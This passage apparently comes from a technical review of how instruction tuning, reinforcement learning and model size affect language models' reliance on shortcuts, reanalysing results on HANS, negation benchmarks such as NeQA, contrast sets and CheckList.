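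| code-davinci-002 | – | None (base model of GPT-3.5, pre-trained on text and code) |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | The same supervised method |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from human comparisons |

Mueller and colleagues label text-davinci-001 "GPT-3", but it is a tuned model. They did not test its base model, davinci, so their results don't include a matched tuned and untuned pair for GPT-3. Comparing text-davinci-001 with the untuned code-davinci-002 would not isolate the effect of tuning, because code-davinci-002 is also a newer model.

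Even the effects of supervised tuning and reinforcement learning are hard to separate. In the comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post about these models, one reader reports Jan Leike of OpenAI as saying that the rated outputs used for supervised tuning came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its effects by imitation.

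### How tuning changed the scores

The last three columns of the table break down accuracy on the non-entailed items, where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

| Accuracy on HANS (%) | Entailed | Not entailed | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (base) | 98 | 60 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| Flan-PaLM (tuned) | 100 | 39 | 78 | 36 | 3 |
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 92 | 81 | 99 | 70 | 74 |
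| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 72 | 91 | 98 | 86 | 88 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 97 | 70 | 99 | 50 | 61 |
| GPT-4 (tuned) | 97 | 64 | 94 | 48 | 49 |

Instruction tuning lowered PaLM's score by 21 points on non-entailed items and raised it by about two on entailed ones. The drop is about five times its standard error if the items are independent, and it appears under all three heuristics. OpenAI's supervised tuning had the opposite effect. Text-davinci-002 scored 10 points higher than its base on non-entailed items and 20 points lower on entailed ones. Reinforcement learning then more than reversed both changes in text-davinci-003. If both labels count equally, every tuned model in these comparisons did worse than its base, by 10 points for Flan-PaLM, 5 for text-davinci-002 and 3 for text-davinci-003, though the last difference is too small to trust.

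All six models do far better than BERT on non-entailed lexical overlap items, so word overlap alone does not mislead most of them. They have more trouble when the whole hypothesis appears inside the premise. PaLM, for example, usually answers correctly that an actor paid by a judge did not pay the judge, but often answers that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that size does not fully explain the differences between models. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 94% on entailed and 68% on non-entailed items, slightly better overall than PaLM with 540 billion. They also cite Si and colleagues, who found that RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3 performed similarly on HANS after training on MNLI. But Mueller and colleagues tested only the largest PaLM and Llama 2 models, and OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of GPT-3.5 and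 GPT-4, so their results do not show what happens when a developer enlarges a model and changes nothing else. Bhargava and colleagues came closer to measuring that.

### Separating label bias from discrimination

A model can lose accuracy on non-entailed items because it has become worse at distinguishing them from entailed ones or because it has become more biased toward answering "entailment". Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each item provides some evidence for entailment and that the model answers "entailment" when this evidence passes a threshold. It also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed for each kind of item, with the same spread for both.

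Let H be the share of entailed items that the model labels "entailment", and F the share of non-entailed items that it gives the same label. H is the accuracy on entailed items and F is 1 minus the accuracy on the others. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how far apart the model places the two kinds of item, and is 0 if the model cannot tell them apart. The threshold (c) is 0 if the model has no preference between the labels, negative if it favours "entailment" and positive if it favours "not entailed".

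Mueller and colleagues did not make this calculation. The values here are this reference's own, calculated from their published percentages. For code-davinci-002, H = 0.92 and F = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This gives z(0.92) = 1.41 and z(0.19) = −0.88, so d′ is 2.28 and c is −0.26.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 0.92 | 0.19 | 2.28 | −0.26 |
| text-davinci-002 (supervised tuning) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 1.92 | +0.38 |
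| text-davinci-003 (reinforcement learning added) | 0.97 | 0.30 | 2.40 | −0.68 |

Across the items, tuning appears to have changed label bias more than discrimination. Supervised tuning moved the threshold by 0.64, about seven times the standard error of that change, and lowered sensitivity by 0.36, about twice its standard error. Reinforcement learning moved the threshold back by 1.06 and raised sensitivity by 0.48. Neither kind of tuning left a model clearly better than the base at telling entailed items from the others.

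These totals pool three heuristics, however, and calculating sensitivity separately for each gives a different result. Between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, sensitivity fell from 2.85 to 1.52 on subsequence items and from 2.39 to 1.53 on constituent items, and barely changed on lexical overlap. Supervised tuning therefore seems to have damaged discrimination on two of the three heuristics. Pooling hides much of this because the base model's threshold varied widely between heuristics, which lowers its pooled sensitivity, while the tuned model's threshold was similar for all three. These estimates are rough, with only 100 items per cell, but they are a good reason not to attribute the whole effect to label bias.

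PaLM has a pooled sensitivity of 2.31 and a threshold of −0.90. Flan-PaLM got 299 of the 300 entailed items right, with a sensitivity of 2.43 and a threshold of −1.50. Two more errors on entailed items would lower Flan-PaLM's sensitivity to 2.05, so the shift towards answering "entailment" is clearer than the gain in sensitivity.

That shift could reflect a general tendency to say yes or a stronger reliance on the heuristics. HANS results cannot distinguish the two because every HANS item fits one of the heuristics. Separating them would require ordinary NLI items with little word overlap between premise and hypothesis, given in the same prompt. A model that says yes too often would accept non-entailed hypotheses on those items too.

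### Did NLI data teach Flan-PaLM the heuristics?

Flan-PaLM's losses may have occurred because its tuning data contained NLI examples that taught it the shortcuts, though Mueller and colleagues did not test this. The later Flan data includes NLI tasks, and if these resemble MNLI, they contain many more examples that support the heuristics than contradict them.

Experiments on smaller models show that this can happen. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) found that models given an NLI prompt could reject some misleading HANS items before any fine-tuning. As they were fine-tuned on more MNLI examples, their median accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap items fell below 10%, while accuracy on entailed ones reached 100%. Bhargava and colleagues found a similar effect in RoBERTa, which did well on both MNLI and HANS when trained on a selected quarter of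 MNLI but lost its HANS performance after they added another 13% of the data.

Flan-PaLM's results only partly resemble those of the fine-tuning experiments, where performance suffered most on lexical overlap. Flan-PaLM still scored 78% on that category. Training on many tasks besides NLI may also have made Flan-PaLM more likely to answer yes in general. Tuning PaLM on the same mixture without the NLI data and rerunning HANS would test this directly.

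### Chain-of-thought prompting

Mueller and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include intermediate reasoning. For HANS, the examples gave the grammatical role of certain words in each sentence before the answer. Most models did worse with this prompting, even though most HANS items depend on sentence structure.

With this prompt, accuracy on non-entailed items fell from 81% to 59% for code-davinci-002, from 91% to 57% for text-davinci-002 and from 70% to 48% for text-davinci-003. All three improved on entailed items. Text-davinci-001 fell from 82% to 2% on non-entailed items. Mueller and colleagues interpret these drops as greater reliance on the heuristics. By the same signal detection calculation, the sensitivity of code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 hardly changed, at 2.11 and 2.06, while both thresholds moved to about −0.8, so the reasoning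 mostly made these two models more likely to answer "entailment". The sensitivity of text-davinci-001 fell from 1.07 to 0.27.

A sample output in the paper suggests one way the reasoning can fail. Asked whether "The lawyer was advised by the actor" means that the lawyer advised the actor, the model gives the wrong subject for the second sentence, attributes each verb to the wrong sentence and concludes "Yes". Listing grammatical roles doesn't help when the model gets them wrong, and the format includes no step for comparing who did what.

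There were exceptions. Flan-PaLM improved from 39% to 46% on non-entailed items, mostly on lexical overlap. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, improved from 69% to 79% on non-entailed items but lost 21 points on entailed ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's chat model, fell to 8% on entailed and 9% on non-entailed items. A preference for one label cannot produce low scores on both, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

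The result may depend on this style of reasoning. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tests models on several kinds of NLI shortcut. It found that worked examples alone did not prevent shortcut use and suggests that chain-of-thought prompting may be more effective. Mueller and colleagues note that further work on their prompts could improve the scores.

### Syntactic transformations, code and reinforcement learning

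Each HANS question has a yes-or-no answer, so a model's preference for one answer can distort the result. Mueller and colleagues ran two other tests in which models had to rewrite a sentence. In the question task, the model turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the model should move "haven't", but a model that takes the first auxiliary moves "have". In the tense task, the model rewrites sentences such as "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras" in the present tense. The verb should agree with "yak", but a model relying on word position makes it agree with "ravens".

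As in HANS, a correct rule s competes with a shortcut p. The worked examples in the prompt fit both rules, so they do not reveal which one the researchers want. One test set contains additional items that fit both rules and measures whether the model has learned the task at all. In the other, only s gives the right answer, so a model relying entirely on p scores 0%.

Most models learned the tasks, but they differed widely on the second test set. In the question task, most errors came from moving whichever auxiliary had no negation, even though half the verbs in the prompt's examples were negative. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama did much better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and code-davinci-002 did best among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that pre-training on code improves this kind of generalisation, perhaps because programs are nested and reading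 them requires keeping track of distant elements.

The evidence for that claim is mixed. The CodeLlama model that Mueller and colleagues used differs from Llama 2 in size and instruction tuning as well as in code pre-training. In the GPT-3.5 series, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 share the pre-training of their base model, code-davinci-002, so code cannot explain why the base model beat them. The gap must come from their later training, which makes this another case where tuning lowered performance on deceptive items. Code pre-training also brought no significant advantage on HANS.

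Mueller and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may harm generalisation, because text-davinci-003 consistently did worse than text-davinci-002 on items that can be solved only with the correct rule. They call this finding preliminary and ask for experiments that vary the training directly. The HANS results give it limited support, because text-davinci-003 did worse on non-entailed items but better on entailed ones, and its pooled sensitivity was higher. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and their training data is undisclosed, so other differences between them could explain the results.

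### How far the HANS results reach

The 300 non-entailed items in Mueller and colleagues' test come from only 15 templates, about 20 items each. Items from one template differ mainly in their vocabulary, so a model may get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. The standard errors given above treat the items as independent and are therefore too small. All the scores without chain of thought come from one style of question, "Is it definitely true", which sets a strict standard. A different wording might move the thresholds of base and tuned models by different amounts. HANS has also been public since 2019, and for most of these models nobody outside the companies can check whether it was in the training data.

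Two other studies come close to providing another matched comparison on HANS. Madaan and colleagues tested six models on it, but all were base models, so the results don't show the effect of tuning. Ye and colleagues compared the GPT-3.5 models on altered items, but not on HANS. In one of their tasks, the model judges a reviewer's opinion of a single feature of a laptop. With three worked examples in the prompt, the base model, code-davinci-002, scored 97.0% on the original reviews and 64.3% after an alteration that reverses the opinion of that feature. The scores were 85.5% and 56.7% for text-davinci-002, and 86.0% and 59.1% for text-davinci-003. The tuned models lost slightly less accuracy than the base model but scored lower on both the original and altered reviews. Ye and colleagues tested the base model on only 100 items, too few to be sure of its lead on the altered reviews.

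## Negation tests in GPT-3, InstructGPT and FLAN-T5

Adding the word "not" to a question usually reverses the answer. A model that relies on word associations will link "beagle" with "dog" whether the sentence reads "A beagle is a type of dog" or "A beagle is not a type of dog". Negated items therefore resemble the deceptive half of HANS, where a shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

On negated questions, a model that does better on the affirmative versions can score lower. Suppose a model ignores "not" in two-option questions. If it gets 60% of the affirmative versions right, it will get 40% of the negated ones right. A larger model that gets 90% of the affirmative versions right will get only 10% of the negated ones. This is an example of inverse scaling, which *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) defines as performance on a task getting worse while the model gets better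 at predicting text. If a still larger model begins to take the negation into account, accuracy rises again and the curve is U-shaped.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute both patterns to a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models can do neither task and answer at random. Larger models learn the distractor task, recalling that beagles are dogs, and confidently give the wrong answer. Only models that can also process the negation do the real task.

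### Instructions to give the wrong answer

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) put the negation in the instruction. They took 300 items from each of nine datasets, covering commonsense reasoning, sentence completion and factual questions, and gave the models each item under two prompts, such as "Generate the correct answer to the following question" and "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question". The second prompt changes the task, so the model's answer should change too, and the experiment therefore does not test prompt robustness.

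They tested GPT-3 at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and OPT models over a similar range. In both families, larger models did better with the original prompts and worse with the negated ones, and the average of the two accuracies stayed near 50%. A model that picks the same option under both prompts is right under exactly one of them, so its average is 50%. Random guessing gives the same average, even with more than two options, because every option but one counts as right under the negated prompt. The average therefore doesn't show whether a model is guessing or ignoring the negation, but the gap between the two accuracies grew with size, which suggests that the larger models were ignoring it.

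The tuned models T0, at 3 and 11 billion parameters, and InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, did slightly better overall, but their larger versions also did worse on negated prompts than their smaller ones. Three 13-year-olds who took part of the test beat the best method by 31.3 points on the average of both prompts.

Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned small OPT models on negated prompts. Accuracy on those prompts rose, but accuracy on the original prompts fell, and the average of the two stayed near 50%. The models had probably learned to pick implausible answers regardless of the instruction. The researchers suspect that negated instructions are too rare in pre-training text for models to learn from, but they did not test this.

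### NeQA in the Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for datasets on which larger models do worse. One of the 11 winners was NeQA, a set of two-option questions with negation. For the contest, its creators took 300 questions from an existing science dataset and inserted "not" after "is". Human workers agreed with 98% of the answers in a sample.

Small models scored near chance. Beyond about 10²² floating-point operations of pre-training, accuracy fell below chance for GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models. The Anthropic models included a base series and two tuned ones, one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Tuning therefore did not prevent inverse scaling in these models, although McKenzie and colleagues tested them with plain text instead of the dialogue format used in their tuning. In a tuned OpenAI series, accuracy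 fell and then rose with scale. Google's PaLM improved slightly at its largest size but still scored below its smallest version.

In another winning task, tuning made inverse scaling stronger. The model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models corrected the mistake more often, and the trend was steepest in the tuned OpenAI series and in Anthropic's reinforcement learning series, even though developers had trained both to follow instructions.

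### What tuning changed on NeQA

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) expanded NeQA to 1,718 questions and tested 17 models on 100 of them. A typical item is "Lizards do not have a?" with the options "tail" and "song". They drew the 100 from parts of the dataset where accuracy on the original questions rose clearly with model size. This selection makes a decline on the negated versions easier to see, but the effect may be smaller across the whole dataset.

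The tests used several prompts. One included a hint to choose the wrong answer to the original question whenever a question contained a negation. Another gave chain-of-thought examples that first answered the question without the negation and then chose the other option. OpenAI sold instruction-tuned versions of two GPT-3 base models, curie and the larger davinci, so the results cover the four conditions of the ideal experiment: each model size with and without instruction tuning.

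| Accuracy (%) | Original questions | Negated, no help | Negated, hint | Negated, worked examples | Negated, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curie (base, 6.7 billion parameters) | 61 | 36 | 35 | 51 | 53 |
| text-curie-001 (tuned) | 51 | 48 | 48 | 45 | 47 |
| davinci (base, 175 billion) | 76 | 33 | 51 | 22 | 65 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 88 | 31 | 49 | 9 | 89 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned, newer base) | 94 | 56 | 88 | 79 | 98 |
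| text-davinci-003 (tuned, newer base) | 95 | 71 | 86 | 80 | 98 |

Without help, tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy on the negated questions by 12 points and lowered the larger model's by 2. The interaction between tuning and scale is −14 points, with a standard error of about 10, so it could be due to chance. The smaller model's gain is also misleading, because its accuracy on the original questions fell from 61% to 51%. Tuning seems to have moved it towards guessing on both kinds of question. The larger model improved by 12 points on the original questions but was no better at handling "not".

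Worked examples lowered the larger pair's accuracy on the negated questions. Davinci scored 76% on the original questions and 22% on the negated ones, and text-davinci-001 scored 88% and 9%. If they had ignored every negation, they would have scored 24% and 12% on the negated questions. The examples seem to have made both models more reliably answer the original question instead of the negated one. Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy, and the tuned model scored 89% with it, compared with 65% for the untuned model. But the chain-of-thought examples spelled out the procedure for handling a negation, so the tuned model was better at copying a procedure and had not started to use the negation without being shown how.

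Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy across the tuned OpenAI models as U-shaped. Without help, it falls from about 50% for the smallest models to 31% for text-davinci-001, then rises to 56% and 71% for two models built on a newer base model of undisclosed size. The fall reflects model size, but the rise could come from the new base model, the new tuning or both.

### Combining two skills into one curve

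The researchers explain the different curves by splitting NeQA into two skills. Let q be a model's accuracy on the original questions, and n the probability that it treats a negated sentence differently from the original. On two-option questions, the expected accuracy on NeQA is

A = q·n + (1 − q)(1 − n)

Accuracy equals 1 − q when n = 0, so it falls as knowledge grows, and it equals q when n = 1, so it rises. In the tests, q rose fairly steadily with model size, while n stayed near zero and then jumped. Accuracy therefore falls with size if n never jumps, rises if n jumps early, and follows a U-shape if n jumps in the middle of the size range.

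Zhang and colleagues estimated n by asking models whether pairs such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" were the same or different. Guessing gives 50%, so an accuracy of r on this test means n = (r − 0.5)/0.5. Text-davinci-003 scored 99%, so n = 0.98. With q = 0.95, the formula predicts 93% on NeQA, but the model scored 71% without the hint and 86% with it. For text-davinci-002, the formula predicts 85%, and the scores were 56% and 88%. These models could recognise a negation when asked about it directly but often failed to apply it while answering another question. Zhang and colleagues use the formula to explain the curves' shapes and do not claim that it predicts exact scores.

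They also tested, on a small scale, the idea that models see too few negations in training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences followed by a statement such as "This does suggest it is good" or "This does not suggest it is good". When 0.01% of the statements contained a negation, larger models did worse on negated test items. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose as model size increased, and at 1% it rose with size. Instruction tuning could therefore improve performance on negation just by adding more negated text, without any general effect of learning to follow instructions.

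### Six benchmarks in Truong et al.

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) make the strongest published claim for tuning over size on negation. In *Language models are not naysayers*, they write that instruction tuning "has much greater impact than model scaling" on a model's ability to reason with negation.

Two of their six benchmarks are cloze tests, in which the model continues a sentence. MKR-NQ contains negated facts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", and MWR asks for words with the opposite or the same meaning, as in "Demand is an antonym of". Each item has a list of wrong continuations. The researchers take the model's k most likely words and calculate a weighted hit rate:

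WHR = (probability on listed wrong words) / (probability on all k words)

If the top two words have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first is on the list, the rate is 0.75, where lower is better.

In the other four benchmarks, the model chooses a label. In SAR, it labels a pair of words as synonyms or antonyms. NegNLI consists of items from SNLI, MNLI and RTE with "not" added to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. NaN-NLI has negations that cover only part of a clause, as in "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had", which entails that some people have not had them. MoNLI tests how negation reverses entailment between specific and general words. For example, owning a dog entails owning a mammal, but not owning a mammal entails not owning a dog.

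The table gives results for prompts without worked examples. In the "negation prompt" columns, the prompt tells the model that the task involves negation or, for SAR, defines the two labels.

| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-J, 6 billion | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, negation prompt | FLAN-T5-XXL, negation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKR-NQ (error, %) | – | 8.3 | 17.2 | 19.5 | – | – |
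| MWR (error, %) | – | 12.5 | 48.8 | 50.4 | – | – |
| SAR (accuracy, %) | 50 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 78.0 | 50.7 |
| SNLI-neg (accuracy, %) | 33 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 47.7 |
| MNLI-neg (accuracy, %) | 33 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| RTE-neg (accuracy, %) | 50 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| NaN-NLI (accuracy, %) | 33 | 29.8 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 37.6 |
| MoNLI (accuracy, %) | 50 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |

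Size made almost no difference to NLI accuracy among the smaller base models, which ranged from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and their accuracy was mostly at or below chance. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by 18 to 37 points on four of the five NLI tests.

On the cloze tests, by contrast, errors increased with size among the smaller models, were higher still for GPT-3, and rose by another 2.3 and 1.6 points for InstructGPT. The measure may exaggerate this trend because it counts a prediction as an error only if the word is on a fixed list. When Truong and colleagues asked GPT-J for an antonym of "finale", one of its top predictions was "last", which was wrong but not on the list. A small model that predicts irrelevant words can therefore get a low error rate without understanding negation.

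InstructGPT also scored 7 points below GPT-3 on MoNLI. With 200 items, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the two models may be equally poor. But the negation prompt lowered InstructGPT's score to 40%, nearly three standard errors below chance, which suggests a systematic mistake. Truong and colleagues think the model applied the inference from "dog" to "animal" to negated sentences, where that inference is invalid. ChatGPT, InstructGPT's successor, gave this kind of reasoning when they asked it to explain an answer. Being better at ordinary entailment may have made InstructGPT worse on these items, as the distractor explanation would predict.

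### Does the comparison separate tuning from size?

The column labelled GPT-3 shows results for text-davinci-001, which was already tuned, and InstructGPT is text-davinci-003, built on the newer base model code-davinci-002. Using a tuned model instead of base GPT-3 may not have mattered much, since davinci and text-davinci-001 did about equally badly on NeQA without help. The change of base model is a bigger problem, because code-davinci-002 handled most deceptive HANS items correctly before any tuning and might have done well on negation too. Neither Truong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested it. InstructGPT's lead therefore combines the effects of a new base model, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning.

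FLAN-T5-XXL seems to offer better evidence, because it has only 11 billion parameters, about one sixteenth as many as GPT-3. However, both models are tuned, so comparing them cannot show what tuning adds to either one. FLAN-T5-XXL beats GPT-3 on only two of the five NLI tasks in the preprint's results table, SNLI-neg and RTE-neg, although the preprint says it wins on most. It trails by half a point on MNLI-neg, 4 points on MoNLI and 9 on NaN-NLI. Its average across the five is 6 points higher only because its leads on SNLI-neg and RTE-neg are large. The result is still respectable for a much smaller model.

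The prompts also differed, in that FLAN-T5's included the sentence about negation and GPT-3's did not. That sentence raised InstructGPT's scores by 3 to 8 points on every NLI test except MoNLI. Truong and colleagues say they saw no such benefit in other models, but they give no score for FLAN-T5 without the sentence, so the sentence's effect on this comparison is unknown.

They also acknowledge that InstructGPT's gains could come from similar tasks in its undisclosed tuning data. The concern is more concrete for FLAN-T5, because its tuning data includes NLI tasks. It beats GPT-3 only on two parts of NegNLI, which reuses items from standard NLI sets. But familiarity with the task cannot fully explain FLAN-T5's results, since it scored near chance on MNLI-neg.

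As with ANLI, instruction tuning may have improved NLI in general rather than the handling of negation specifically, and comparing two models that differ only in tuning would not settle this. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the original SNLI, MNLI and RTE items under the same prompts, so GPT-3's 26.7% on SNLI-neg may reflect difficulty with negation or with three-way NLI itself. NeQA avoids this problem by pairing each negated question with its original.

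In these results, OpenAI's models from late 2022 handled negation in NLI much better than its earlier ones, an improvement that adding parameters to small base models had not produced. It is unclear how much of it came from instruction tuning. In the closest matched comparison, between davinci and text-davinci-001 on NeQA, tuning gave no benefit unless the prompt demonstrated the procedure.

### Tuning templates without negation

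Instruction tuning may not help with negated instructions if the tuning data contains none. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superfluous Instruction* that FLAN's templates include only positive instructions. A FLAN model that fails when told to give an "incorrect" answer may be unable to process negation, or it may have learned that instructions always ask for the right answer. Experiments that swap "correct" for "incorrect" cannot distinguish between these explanations.

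The researchers added a negated phrase that leaves the task unchanged: "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". They then replaced "unrelated" with synonyms and "text" with nouns common in FLAN's templates. With "text" replaced, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, 6.7 for the 11-billion version and 19.8 for FLAN-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters and a different base model.

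The negation probably did not cause most of these losses. The phrase lowered FLAN-UL2's MMLU score by 1.2 points when the noun was "answers" and by 35.1 when it was "questions", although both versions contained "without generating". The second drop left accuracy at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Suzuki and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting to words in the templates, but they did not test the untuned base models, so they could not check whether tuning created the problem. Their observation about positive templates is still a plausible explanation for why T0 and FLAN models fail on negated instructions, but it needs a direct test, such as tuning the same base model with and without negated templates.

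### "Incorrect" and "not correct" in 2026

Newer models still give different answers depending on how a question expresses negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The correct answer is yes. The negated version replaces "true" with "false", which makes the correct answer no.

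The researchers also compared two ways of writing the same negation. Models averaged 52.3% accuracy when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and 33.6% when it began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". The difference was largest in some of the strongest models. With the "not" wording, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 77.6% to 13.7% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. This resembles a result from NeQA, where GPT-3 showed no clear inverse scaling on questions negated with a prefix such as "un-".

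The low scores may reflect an ambiguous question rather than a failure to process "not". As Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, people often use "Is it not correct that ...?" to invite agreement, and "yes" then means that the statement is correct. Under that reading, the answer key reverses and Sonnet's 17.5% becomes 82.5%, slightly above its accuracy with the prefix. Ignoring "not" would produce the same answers, so the scores do not show whether a model missed the word or read the question as rhetorical. Sonnet's good results with "incorrect" at least show that it can handle negation when the wording is unambiguous.

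This ambiguity also makes the effect of size hard to interpret. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy on the "not" questions fell from 52.6% at 4 billion parameters to 29.0% at 12 billion and 18.2% at 27 billion, while accuracy with the prefix fell from 53.1% to 42.5%. The steeper fall looks like inverse scaling, but larger models may instead be more likely to read the question as an invitation to agree.

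Many of the smaller models were insensitive to the wording because they favoured one answer throughout. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answered "yes" to 83% of the prefix questions and 88% of the "not" questions. To expose such label bias, the researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. The bias tended to shrink with size in three of the four families tested, though not steadily, and tended to grow in the fourth, DeepSeek-R1.

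The benchmark does not compare base models with their tuned versions, so it cannot show whether tuning caused or reduced these differences. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and read only the first answer token, so the models might do better if allowed to reason first. Asking the models to judge a negated statement as true or false, rather than to answer a negated question, would remove the ambiguity.

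## What greater size alone changes: contrast sets, behavioural tests and word removal

So far, this report has discussed size mainly as a rival explanation for the effects of tuning. The evidence on size itself is mixed. GPT-3 stayed near chance on ANLI at almost every size, Llama 3.1 improved with each increase in size, and BERT began to improve on HANS only at about 100 million parameters. The clearest evidence comes from comparing models from one family that differ in size but share training data. The choice of test also matters, because a larger model can have higher average accuracy and still rely on a shortcut.

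### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) proposed that the people who build a test set also write small edits of its items, usually ones that change the correct answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one task, the model reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" and decides which event came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order, so a model that overlooks this word gets one version wrong.

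The main measure is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right. Suppose each set has two items with opposite answers. A model that ignores the edit between them gets one right in every set, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. A model that guesses at random also has 50% accuracy on average, but its consistency is 25%.

BERT, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of the pairs. Its error rates on the two versions, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs in which it got at least one version wrong. If the original score holds for the reviews that were edited, BERT hardly ever got both versions wrong, so nearly all its failures came from giving both the same label. The edited reviews were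 not much harder for people. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on items that others in the group had written and scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits.

Contrast sets are written without checking a model's answers, so unlike ANLI, they do not target a particular model's weaknesses. Like other challenge sets, they can expose a failure, but they do not prove that a model has the skill being tested.

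### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the software engineering practice of testing each function of a program separately. Their method, CheckList, uses templates to generate many simple items that require a particular capability, such as handling negation or the order of events. One template produces sentences like "I didn't love the food." Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of the items in that test.

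Other CheckList tests compare a model's answers before and after an edit. In an invariance test, the answer should stay the same, for example when the edit changes the city named in a tweet about an airline. In a directional test, the answer should either change in a specified direction or stay the same. For example, adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet's sentiment more positive. Neither kind of test needs labelled data. As with prompt robustness, though, a model can pass invariance tests by giving every item the same answer.

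CheckList exposed serious errors in models that scored well on ordinary tests. RoBERTa was 91.3% accurate at deciding whether two questions from Quora were duplicates. Yet it failed 98.6% of pairs that mean the same thing in active and passive form, such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?". It also failed every pair that swaps who does what to whom, such as "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?". BERT had the same difficulty with these roles on HANS.

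### Nineteen models from 60 million to 13 billion parameters

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked whether larger models had solved these problems. They fine-tuned 19 models from five families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5) on ordinary training data, one task at a time, and tested them on challenge sets. They also ran narrower tests on Mistral, Llama 2 and TÜLU 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. The results are now dated, but few other studies compare so many model sizes under the same task training.

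Some challenge sets were no longer very difficult. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary test data, the best score was 95.7% on the edited film reviews and 97.9% on Breaking NLI, which tests simple inferences about word meanings. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, an 11-billion-parameter T5 had the best score, 98.9%. But a DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters scored 98.5%, so a model did not have to be large to avoid the heuristic that had caused BERT to fail.

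Other sets remained hard. The best scores were 70.3% on the subsequence part of HANS and 71.2% on the constituent part, the two parts on which PaLM and GPT-3.5 also did worst. The best scores on the three rounds of ANLI were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%. No model scored above 50.9% on PAWS-QQP, a set of question pairs with heavily overlapping words.

Better training data helped with some of these failures. Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 on WANLI, a higher-quality NLI dataset, and the model no longer failed on any part of HANS. However, they judged failure by the gap between ordinary and challenge accuracy, which was easier to close because the model's ordinary accuracy was only 78.3%.

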